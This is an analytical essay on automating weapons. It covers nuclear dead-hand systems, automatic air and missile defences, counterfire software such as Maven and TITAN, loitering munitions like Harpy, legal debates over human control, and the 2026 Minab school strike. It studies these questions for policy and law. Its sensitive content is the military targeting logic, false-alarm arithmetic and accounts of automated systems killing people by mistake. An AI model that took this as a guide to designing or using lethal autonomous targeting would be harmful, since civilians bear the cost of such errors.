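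Few responders would have 400 warheads left. A responder with the 80 in the Soviet document would do best to aim one at each of 80 silos. About 20 of those silos would be loaded, so the strike would destroy 16 missiles and leave 34.

Satellites that detect the heat of a launch could in principle record which silos had fired, if they kept working during a nuclear attack and could pass the data to whatever picks the targets. Perimeter's known sensors cannot do this because they measure explosions inside Russia. Russia's satellites might not be able to either, since headlines in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive* put their number at apparently three in March 2025 and describe them as "not in good shape" that December. A correct list of loaded silos would also go out of date. Perimeter may wait for up to an hour before launching, and a land-based missile then takes about half an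 hour to arrive, which gives the opponent plenty of time to fire the other 50.

Automatic retaliation therefore tends towards targets that are still worth hitting after the opponent attacks. Cities are the obvious ones, but naval bases, army depots and arms factories also keep much of their value, so a responder could be limited to military targets and still have something to hit. The target list that Acton proposed in 2023, which excludes nuclear forces but includes conventional forces and war industry, would suit such a responder better than a list of silos that may already be empty. Strikes on ports and factories would still kill civilians, because many of them are in cities.

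The pressure to target cities is probably greatest on the states most likely to automate retaliation. Horowitz and colleagues expect countries that doubt their forces would survive a first strike to accept more of the risks of automation. Those countries can also expect to have the fewest warheads left after a strike, which gives them more reason to target cities.

### A commitment that cannot be withdrawn

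Once an attack has destroyed a country, the survivors might decide not to retaliate, because killing millions of the enemy's civilians would not bring anyone back. An opponent who expects them to hold back might risk attacking. Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws out his steering wheel, only the other can swerve. An automatic system would similarly remove the survivors' choice about whether to retaliate.

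This argument is stronger for threats against cities than for threats against forces. Even after deterrence had failed, leaders would have a reason to destroy the opponent's remaining missiles, since this would limit further damage to their own country. Destroying the opponent's cities would not serve that purpose, so a threat to do so depends more on automation to be credible. Automation therefore adds less to a system limited to military targets.

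A commitment to retaliate also has to be known to the adversary to deter it, yet the Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter. According to Horowitz and colleagues, former Soviet officers said the system was meant to influence their own leaders. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies can wait to see whether an alarm is real. In the 1980s, Soviet officials did discuss telling the adversary when a fully automatic mode was activated, but this was part of the plan that never won enough support.

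In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear strategy, called for an automated US system in *America Needs a Dead Hand*, an article available from Air University. Their main concern was time. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine's missile about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six. They suggested that the president could choose responses in advance, and that artificial intelligence could then detect an attack, select a suitable approved response and direct the forces. They also considered more survivable mobile missiles, pre-emptive attack, and weapons near an opponent's borders that would put the opponent under the same time pressure. They did not insist on the automated option, and they warned that artificial intelligence would not solve every problem.

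Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, acknowledged that most of the reaction to the original article was critical. Five years after that article, the two men set out a more detailed design in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published by War on the Rocks. A newly elected president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode the system would only recommend the best-fitting stored response, while in automatic mode it would authorise that response itself. During a crisis the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the opponent about the switch.

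This design could include a targeting constraint, because the president could leave cities out of every stored response. Its weak point is how the software matches a real attack to a stored scenario. Suppose one scenario is an attack on American missile fields, answered by strikes on military bases, and another is an attack on American cities, answered by strikes on cities. A real attack on a bomber base beside a city would resemble both. The software would have to choose between them in a case the president never considered, and its choice could decide whether millions of people die.

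### False alarms

In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on high clouds for the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction, although he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were even. People who oppose automating nuclear launches often cite him, since a machine might have passed the alarm on. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes the incident as less dangerous than most accounts suggest, because nobody would have launched on an alert without actual explosions. Perimeter has the same requirement, which protects it from this kind of error. Lowther and McGiffin's system would not have this protection, because it is meant to respond to weapons still in flight.

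As a safeguard, Lowther and McGiffin propose having several differently designed algorithms assess the same data and calling in a human if they disagree. But the algorithms may all misread an image of sunlit clouds in the same way. Lowther and McGiffin also want to keep the existing American practice of confirming satellite warnings by radar, which is a much better check but uses up some of the time the system is supposed to save.

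Nuclear attacks are so rare that even infrequent false alarms can make up a large share of all alarms. If the chance of a real attack on any day of a crisis is one in 10,000, and the system raises a convincing false alarm on one day in 10,000, about half of its alarms will be false. Engineers also cannot tune the system on data from past nuclear missile attacks, because there have been none.

A false alarm would still be dangerous under a counterforce limit. If the opponent has fired nothing, all 200 of his silos are full, so a reply with 400 warheads would destroy more missiles than it would after a real attack, leaving him about 8. He would see a disarming first strike on its way and would have perhaps half an hour to launch his missiles before they were destroyed.

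### Do automated threats frighten people more?

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested the steering-wheel argument with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 and a vague warning to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read another version in which Vladimir Putin openly threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. The threat either left the decision to Putin or said that artificial intelligence would launch automatically if warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

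The first experiment, in September 2023, split 800 members of the public about evenly between the two forms of the threat. Those who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the others did, and the risk of accidental nuclear use about 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, dropped a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

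The third experiment tested 117 members of Parliament in October 2024, and each of them saw both forms of the threat. They put the chance of nuclear use at 39.1 per cent for the automated threat and 38.5 per cent for the other, yet their support for crossing the line was about 9 points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, or may have found it easier to justify backing down to one.

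These results give some support to the idea that automation makes a threat more effective, but only under favourable conditions. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the Russian order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. A real opponent would seldom have that assurance. The threat was also made in support of an invasion, so the experiments provide little evidence about retaliation for a nuclear attack. Both versions named "military or civilian targets", so the results do not show whether an automated threat against military targets alone would have worked as well.

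### Reprisals against civilians

A government that wanted an automated system to retaliate for the destruction of its cities by destroying the enemy's would need a legal justification. The most likely one is reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy stop violating the law of war. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids reprisals against civilians. Russia and China are parties to it, but the United States never ratified it. Britain and France joined with statements that it does not govern nuclear weapons. States and lawyers disagree about whether customary law, which binds states without a treaty, contains the same ban. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice declined to rule on reprisals, saying only that any right to them would be subject to proportionality.

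Even where the right survives, it would be hard for an automatic system to meet the usual conditions. Britain, which reserved a right to respond to serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians, requires a formal warning and then a decision at the highest level of government. The response may be used only to make the enemy stop. An announced automatic threat might count as the warning, and a president's stored choice as the decision. But a system that launches every remaining missile cannot stop when the enemy does, and if it acts only after the leadership is dead, there may be nobody left to recognise that the enemy has stopped.

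### Pledges to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged, in varying terms, to leave any decision on nuclear use to people. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) lists them as the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

These pledges limit who decides to fire, not what a weapon may hit. They allow a president to order the destruction of a city but forbid a machine to fire on its own at an isolated silo. It is also unclear how much automation they rule out. Russia could cite the duty officers in Perimeter's bunker as evidence of human control, and a president using Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode could argue that a human made the decision months earlier, when choosing the responses.

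## Defensive weapons that fire by themselves

Militaries have long used automatic defences against missiles and shells in combat, whereas no country has carried out automatic nuclear retaliation. Warships have had guns that fire by themselves since 1980, and armies use similar weapons to protect bases and cities. Designers have mostly managed to limit these weapons to one class of target, but a few accidents show how such a limit can fail.

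### From radar echo to gunfire

Phalanx, the US Navy's automatic gun, is also in service with more than twenty other countries, as Sari notes. One of its radars sweeps the air around the ship. The computer combines repeated echoes from the same object into a track of its position, speed and direction, then compares the track with a target profile. An object fits the profile if it is approaching, its speed lies between a set minimum and maximum, and it could still hit the ship. A second radar then follows the object while the gun fires up to 75 rounds a second. This radar also measures where the rounds are going, so the computer can correct the aim until it registers a kill.

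The profile describes only how a missile moves, so other objects can fit it. In February 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an Iraqi missile. Some of the rounds hit the Missouri.

The gun's short range is a separate limit that a software error cannot remove. Phalanx is effective to roughly 1.5 kilometres, which a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers in five seconds. A ship a few kilometres away is usually safe from the gun, but a friendly aircraft overhead is not. In 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American attack aircraft that was towing a practice target, because an officer gave the order to fire before the aircraft was out of range. Both crew members ejected and survived.

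The US Army's Patriot system covers a much larger area. Its radar can follow aircraft more than 100 kilometres away, so its computer has to sort many kinds of object. It classifies each track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar transmissions), mainly from its speed, height and flight path. Patriot also sends aircraft a coded radio challenge, called identification friend or foe, and treats a correct reply as a sign that the aircraft is friendly. An operator approves each launch in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode Patriot launches unless an operator stops it.

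Sorting targets is easier for counter-rocket guns because mortar shells and unguided rockets cannot steer. A radar that measures the first part of a projectile's arc can predict where it will land, and the gun need not fire if that point is outside the defended area. The US Army mounted Phalanx guns on trailers to protect its bases in Iraq, with rounds that explode in the air so that they do not fall on nearby streets. Israel's Iron Dome makes a similar prediction but fires interceptor missiles. Retired US Air Force general David Deptula notes in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that Iron Dome has a completely autonomous mode.

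| System | What the profile relies on | What else limits its fire |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on a ship | Speed and an approaching course | A reach of about 1.5 km |
| Patriot | Speed, height and flight path, plus coded radio replies | Safe corridors for friendly aircraft, and launch approval in semi-automatic mode |
| Counter-rocket gun | A ballistic arc and its predicted end point | The boundary of the defended area, and rounds that destroy themselves |

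Operators can override almost all autonomous weapons now in use, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Phalanx operators have only seconds to do so. The crew's decision about when to put the gun in automatic mode is more useful, because they can make it before anything approaches, with the ship's surroundings in view.

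### Why an incoming missile is the easiest case

Under the law of war, missiles, tanks and warships are military objectives by nature. Other objects qualify only because of where they are, how soldiers are using them or how soldiers intend to use them. For example, a hill may qualify because it overlooks a road, and a school because troops are firing from it.

A target profile can describe what an object is much more easily than what people are doing with it. This matters less for an anti-ship missile, which has no civilian use, than for a vehicle whose use can change. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to carrying ordinary passengers before the strike. The bus has the same shape and heat on both trips, so a weapon trained to recognise it could kill the passengers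 on the second.

An incoming missile has nobody on board, and its course toward the defender shows that it is an attack. Defensive weapons on the open sea have few civilians nearby, and on land armed forces sometimes use barriers to keep civilians away, according to the ICRC's position paper. Counter-rocket guns and Iron Dome often fire above towns, where debris can kill people, but the rocket might have killed more if it had landed.

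Interception is harder than other automated attacks in that holding fire can be more dangerous. If a drone that hunts for tanks holds its fire when its software is unsure, usually the worst result is that a tank escapes, but if a ship's gun does the same, a missile may hit the ship. Designers therefore have reason to make the gun fire on fairly weak evidence.

### When half the engagements are wrong

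Suppose an air-defence system follows 1,000 tracks, 10 of which are hostile. Its software detects 99 per cent of the hostile tracks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the harmless ones. On average, it engages 9.9 hostile objects and 9.9 of the 990 harmless ones. Half of its engagements are therefore against harmless objects, even though it classifies 99 per cent of the tracks correctly.

The share of engagements that are wrong is f(1 − h) / [dh + f(1 − h)], where h is the hostile share of the tracks, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. In the table, d is 99 per cent throughout, while h and f vary.

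| Hostile tracks in 1,000 | False-alarm rate | Hostile objects engaged | Harmless objects engaged | Share of engagements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99 | 9.99 | 91% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.9 | 0.99 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 99 | 9 | 8% |

The same software can therefore be quite reliable during a mass attack and very unreliable on a quiet day. A manufacturer's test with equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks would show about 1 per cent of engagements going wrong, but that figure would be a poor guide to the error rate when most tracks are airliners.

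An engagement zone helps by removing harmless tracks before the software classifies them. If the zone excludes 900 of the 990 harmless tracks in the example and none of the hostile ones, the expected number of wrong engagements falls from 9.9 to 0.9. A good operator also helps. If, without the zone, the operator stops eight out of ten wrong engagements and mistakenly stops one in twenty right ones, about 9.4 right engagements and 2 wrong ones remain, so 17 per cent are wrong. The operator can do this only with information that the computer lacks or has misread, so an operator who relies on the computer's own label adds very little.

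### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles and has automatic modes. The captain authorised the launch of two missiles, and the crew did not use automatic fire.

The cruiser was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. A crew member picked up a radio identification code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and linked it to the airliner's radar track. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Several people in the control room then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat.

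Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty recovered the ship's data and found that Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing steadily. They concluded that the system had worked as designed, and that stress and expectations had probably distorted the crew's perception. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

The displays were partly to blame. The main screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so during the battle someone had to compare successive altitude readings on a smaller screen. The investigation recommended improving the displays.

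Deptula argues that automatic target recognition can reduce misidentification because fatigue, stress and time pressure do not affect software as they affect people. The Vincennes incident is good evidence for that view, since the crew's reports contradicted the computer's correct record. But a fully automatic system might still have fired if its software had attached the F-14 code to the airliner, as the crew did.

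### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In both cases the computer misclassified the aircraft and people failed to correct the error.

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery's radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and launched in self-defence, killing both men aboard the aircraft. The British inquiry found that the classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and should have been narrowed to the threat Iraq posed. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked communications links that might have given it more information. The Patriot crew had also trained to react quickly and trust the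 system. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had reported a false ballistic missile track. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, commanders had by then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby to prevent another such accident. When the false track appeared, an officer who meant only to prepare for a shot ordered a battery to ready its launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

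In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 war. Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties. The board reckoned that the roughly sixty Patriot units deployed could have observed friendly aircraft potentially millions of times, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to occur. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack rather than the conditions crews faced in 2003.

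Deptula also claims that autonomous weapons are not indiscriminate, since by definition they can select targets. These accidents weaken that claim, because Patriot selected the Tornado for the wrong reason. Restricting the system to military objects would not have saved the Tornado, because a bomber is a military object whoever owns it. The constraint on a defensive weapon also has to separate friend from enemy, which the distinction between counterforce and countervalue does not do.

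### Who has to verify the target

Sari's analysis divides the duty to verify a target into four elements. An attacker has to gather information about the object, judge how reliable the information is, decide whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirm that this particular object is the one the weapon will hit.

With a Phalanx gun, the navy decides in advance that anti-ship missiles are lawful targets. The gun does most of the remaining targeting work. Its radars gather the information, its software tests whether the track is good enough to use, and the gun selects an individual object by matching it to the target profile.

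How much a weapon must infer about a target depends on what its sensors measure. Sari compares two Israeli weapons. The Harpy drone circles over an area, detects signals from known air-defence radars and dives onto one. The hostile signal it uses to identify the radar is also what makes the radar a target. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb whose software learns what a type of target looks like. Sari considers a version sent to search for several types, which would have to rely on learned visual features in place of the legally relevant ones. Its reliability would depend on how well the visual features matched the legal ones. Phalanx falls between the two, because a fast, direct approach is good evidence of a missile but other objects can approach in the same way.

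The ICRC wants people to finish verification before they activate the weapon because it holds that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. They have to consider every strike the weapon might make in its area while it is active. The ICRC accepts that this is realistic only under strict limits on targets, area and duration.

Sari objects that nobody can verify a target the machine has yet to pick. This objection has some support in the rulings of international courts, which have insisted on judging targets individually. In the 2009 Dragomir Milošević judgment, for example, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal refused to accept that the kind of zone in which attacks took place made them lawful. Sari concludes that if people had to complete every legal step before activation, no autonomous weapon could be used lawfully. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the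 ICRC and most states do not.

Sari would instead let machines carry out parts of the duty to verify targets, if they do so well enough. He points out that the treaty assigns responsibility for verification but does not specify which tools to use. If people can verify a target more reliably than the machine, and have time to do so, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part. If waiting for a person would defeat the purpose of the attack, the duty may not require human involvement.

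This disagreement has little practical effect for a gun on the open sea, but it matters much more for Patriot. A correct decision before the war that anti-radiation missiles were lawful targets would not have saved the Tornado, because the mistake was about one particular aircraft. This supports Sari's account of when verification must happen. But the British inquiry's call for tighter criteria also supports the ICRC's remedy of narrowing what a weapon can mistake for its target.

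Countries disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Sari reports that Norway requires this to be more likely than not, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The software in the base-rate example would fail even Norway's test, because an object it engages is as likely to be harmless as hostile. Sari thinks the required certainty should vary with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

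A simple calculation illustrates his point. Let p be the chance that a track is hostile, A the number of lives that firing would save if it is, and B the number that firing would take if it is not. On average, firing saves more lives than it takes if pA is greater than (1 − p)B, which is the same as p being greater than B / (A + B). If the track is either a missile that would kill 100 sailors or an airliner with 290 people on board, p must exceed 74 per cent. If it is either the same missile or a cloud of chaff with nobody near it, almost any real chance of a missile is enough. The law involves more than this calculation, but the calculation helps explain why a profile that works well at sea can be reckless under a busy air route.

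### From common practice to a written limit

Automatic weapons have mostly fired at missiles and other military equipment because navies and armies chose to use them that way. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons partly turns this custom into policy by exempting supervised local defence. The original 2012 version covered only crewed ships, vehicles and installations, and the 2023 revision added uncrewed craft.

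The exemption does not limit what other autonomous weapons may hit, because senior officials can approve a weapon that falls outside it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive their review in urgent cases. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand, a standard the displays on the Vincennes might not have met.

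The ICRC wants binding international rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and restrict the rest to military objectives by nature. This last rule is closer to a counterforce limit than the ordinary law of war is. It would allow an automatic weapon to fire at missiles, warships and radars, but not at a bridge or a factory, even when a human commander could lawfully attack them. It would also allow some attacks on launch sites, since a missile launcher is military by nature.

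This restriction appeared in the May and December 2025 drafts of the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, the GGE on LAWS. Those drafts were provisional, and the group worked on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". The draft report of July 2026 no longer included the restriction. In its August working paper, the ICRC asked states to restore it, arguing that without such additions the text would merely restate existing law.

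The group's draft of June 2026, which Sari examines in detail, focuses on human control instead. It requires that autonomous weapons be used only in accordance with the law of war and under appropriate human judgement and control, which need not mean constant direct control. Their functions for choosing and engaging targets should also be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Sari complains that the draft does not indicate which tasks a machine may perform. A navy could comply by carefully supervising a gun that fires at missiles, but the same wording might also allow a supervised weapon that attacks lorries it classifies as carrying ammunition.

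States also disagreed about which weapons the talks covered. In 2018, Britain suggested that the Phalanx gun detects targets that fit parameters set by its controller but does not select them by its own reasoning. Phalanx would then fall outside a definition that requires autonomous selection. The June 2026 draft conflicts with part of this argument, because under the draft a system can count as autonomous even if people set the characteristics of its targets in advance.

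The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after night-time negotiations among the treaty's 128 member states, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). Some of them gave up a lot to reach agreement. In an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for restrictions beyond existing law.

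Turkey had recorded a narrower reservation before the report was adopted. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the wording on human control does not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection, within a mission that a person has already authorised. On that reading, a ship's crew could still leave a defensive gun in automatic mode.

At the treaty's review conference in November 2026, most countries wanted a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate" in the group's new two-year mandate, so the conference settled on "develop".

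The group may still recommend a binding protocol, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Supporters of restricting targets to military objectives by nature have two more years to argue for it, in a forum where the United States and Russia can each block consensus.

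## Striking back at the source of fire

A gun that shoots down a mortar shell has to predict where the shell is going. To stop the next shell, the defender has to work out where this one came from, and the same radar track can reveal both. But fire aimed at the mortar lands on ground the defender may never have seen.

Armies call this counterfire, which means using their own artillery and rockets against the enemy's. Megan Ezekannagha, a law student and field artillery officer in the Texas Army National Guard, describes the American version in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026). Counterfire can be proactive, hitting enemy guns before they shoot, or reactive, hitting them after their fire reveals their position. Reactive counterfire is therefore a form of strike-back.

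### From the shell to the gun

Reactive counterfire usually starts with a radar such as the US Army's Q-53, which detects a shell in flight and measures its position several times. Gravity and air resistance shape the path of an unguided shell, so software can extend the measured curve backwards to the point where it meets the ground, which is the estimated firing position. Errors in the map also affect the estimate. If the shell left the gun at 45 degrees and the map shows the ground there 50 metres too high, the estimate will be off by about 50 metres.

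The radar operators send the position to a fires cell, whose staff check it against other information and make sure the return fire will not cross the path of friendly aircraft. Once someone with authority approves the mission, a fire direction centre calculates the aim and the guns fire. In Ezekannagha's example, a rocket takes about a minute to reach a target 50 kilometres away. Checking, approving and transmitting the mission takes another one or two minutes at best. The enemy crew can drive away in those two or three minutes.

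The army wants to use software to shorten the part of the delay it controls. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from many sensors and produces a ranked queue of targets. TITAN, an intelligence ground station, works closer to the guns and can turn a radar position and supporting intelligence into a recommendation to fire. ASTARTE predicts which aircraft will be in the line of fire. None of the three fires a weapon, so they are decision support systems, and a person still approves each mission.

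Some smaller weapons already turn automatically towards the source of incoming rounds. The trade publisher UST Media describes gun mounts on armoured vehicles that do this and show the operator a magnified picture of the shooter. The operator decides whether to fire, but a programmer could remove that step.

### A place and a time

The radar gives the fires cell a place and a time. A mortar in a school courtyard produces the same kind of track as one in an empty field, so the radar does not show what surrounds the weapon. It also does not show whether the weapon is still there.

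An incoming shell is strong evidence that somebody fired a weapon, and artillery is a military objective by nature. Identifying the target as military is therefore easier than in most automated attacks. A counterforce limit would permit return fire at a mortar in a courtyard even if children were next to it, and only the rules on proportionality and precautions would protect them.

A second problem, similar to that of the empty missile silos, is that the gun may have moved before return fire lands. Suppose enemy crews leave at a random moment between two and six minutes after firing. If return fire lands after three minutes, 75 per cent of them will still be in place, but after five minutes only 25 per cent will be. Rounds that land after a crew has left may hit an empty field or people who have come out to see what happened.

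Checking for civilians before firing back protects them but delays the response. Suppose civilians are near 10 of every 100 firing positions. Using a stored map of schools, hospitals and homes, the system would identify 7 of those 10 positions almost instantly. A drone could find all 10 but would need two minutes to get there.

| Check before firing | Missions fired, out of 100 | Enemy guns hit | Missions that endanger civilians |
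|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 75 | 10 |
| Stored map | 93 | About 70 | 3 |
| Drone, two minutes | 90 | About 23 | 0 |

The stored map prevents most of the danger while blocking very few hits. An army in a hurry will therefore prefer checks it can prepare in advance, and an automated system might use nothing else. The quality of those checks depends on who made the map and when.

### How speed changes what the law expects

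Which precautions are feasible depends partly on the time available. In the second part of her article for the Lieber Institute, Ezekannagha applies the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* to the three systems. She concludes that commanders may lawfully take fewer precautions in reactive counterfire, provided they assess the available information in good faith, than in an attack planned in advance.

Faster software also raises the standard expected of commanders, because it gives them more information in the same two minutes. If TITAN can retrieve a recent picture of the firing position in seconds, a commander has less excuse for not looking at it. Ezekannagha asks whether a commander who fails to understand or use such a system could still be acting in good faith. She thinks commanders must at least learn how these systems work and build them into their procedures.

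Her argument is sound but incomplete, because an army could also use the time it saves to shoot sooner. In the example above, an army that cut a minute from its response would hit 25 more guns out of 100 if it fired immediately. It would have an obvious military reason to do so rather than use the minute to check for civilians.

Ezekannagha also warns that formal approval may not amount to human judgement. If operators cannot change or override the fire command that the software proposes, the software is in effect deciding whether the attack is lawful. She wants commands that operators can edit and staff who can evaluate them independently. These are sensible minimum requirements, but a crew with a minute to act may rarely edit anything.

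She also proposes that, before a battle, units regularly check the data in their systems, put named people in charge of updates, and control who may change the no-strike list, which records places that forces must not attack. The manual likewise suggests reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals to see whether the enemy still uses them for military purposes.

### Harpy and the radar signal

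Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (an expendable attack drone), circles until it finds an air-defence radar to attack. It is probably the closest existing thing to an autonomous counterforce weapon. In *HARPY* (2025), its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, describes it as "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget". The company also advertises that operators can launch it without knowing where the target is.

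A weapon that homes on a radar's live signal avoids relying on old information, because the signal comes from wherever the radar is at that moment, even if its crew has moved it. The crew can switch the radar off, but a weapon that circles can wait for it to come back on.

However, a weapon guided only by radar emissions cannot detect what surrounds the radar, so it would approach a radar in the desert and one beside a hospital in the same way. A headquarters could compare the location with maps and recent photographs, but Sari expects autonomous weapons to have far less processing capacity than a headquarters for the foreseeable future. He thinks they will mostly perform late steps in targeting, such as matching an object to a target profile, and will rely on people or other systems for the earlier steps.

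Harpy also responds to a transmission rather than to an attack, and air-defence radars transmit whether or not anyone has fired. If a country automatically launched Harpys after every missile attack, the weapons could destroy any matching radar in the search area, including one that played no part in the attack. IAI promotes Harpy to forces planning strikes on air defences, and such strikes often open a larger air campaign. An opponent might therefore fear Harpys for the same reason that nuclear powers fear accurate missiles, even though both hit only military targets.

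Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired. Manufacturers advertise most such weapons as needing an operator's approval to strike. Analysts often class Harpy as an autonomous weapon, but Bode and Watts say it is unclear whether any force has fielded it in an autonomous mode. A later model, the Mini Harpy, adds a camera and lets an operator stop the attack at any stage, according to an announcement reported by Janes.

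Bode and Watts want states to restrict autonomous loitering munitions to military objectives by nature, limit where and for how long they can operate, and keep them out of populated areas. Keeping Harpy out of populated areas would probably protect more civilians than restricting its targets, because it is already built to attack only radars.

### The school in Minab

For buildings and other fixed targets, armed forces rely on lists they compile years in advance. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

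The United States made this strike as it opened a war, and people approved the targets, so it was not an automated response. It is still relevant to automated responses because the planners meant to hit a military target, and the school was on the target list as one.

The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), Amnesty International examined an image from December 2025 that shows people in front of the building.

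According to the Los Angeles Times, at least one American analyst noticed changes to the site and recorded them as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main target database, and the site kept its old label. Human Rights Watch cites a New York Times report that officers at US Central Command, which ran the attack, created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

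Planners entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. By the end of the first month the total had reached 13,000, O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

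Maven could have followed a rule against civilian targets and still recommended the school, because software that checks each entry's label will pass a school labelled as a military base. Comparing the entry with a no-strike list helps only if that list draws on different information, since two lists based on the same old database will contain the same mistake. Better evidence was easy to find in this case. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

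### Whose mistake it was

Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed human analysts, not AI, when they spoke to Albergotti in March 2026. They thought the compound had probably been on a list that Central Command had built over decades. Reviewers would normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they saw something odd, they could ask for software to compare old and new satellite pictures. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab.

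Officials involved in the Pentagon's own investigation also described outdated intelligence when they spoke to Bloomberg in September, but they added that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. The officials could not explain where that expectation came from. They also blamed the rush to finalise targets and cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site.

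Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". A spokesperson told Bloomberg there was no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said the company had since added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind each target, and that the tools had already caught some anomalies.

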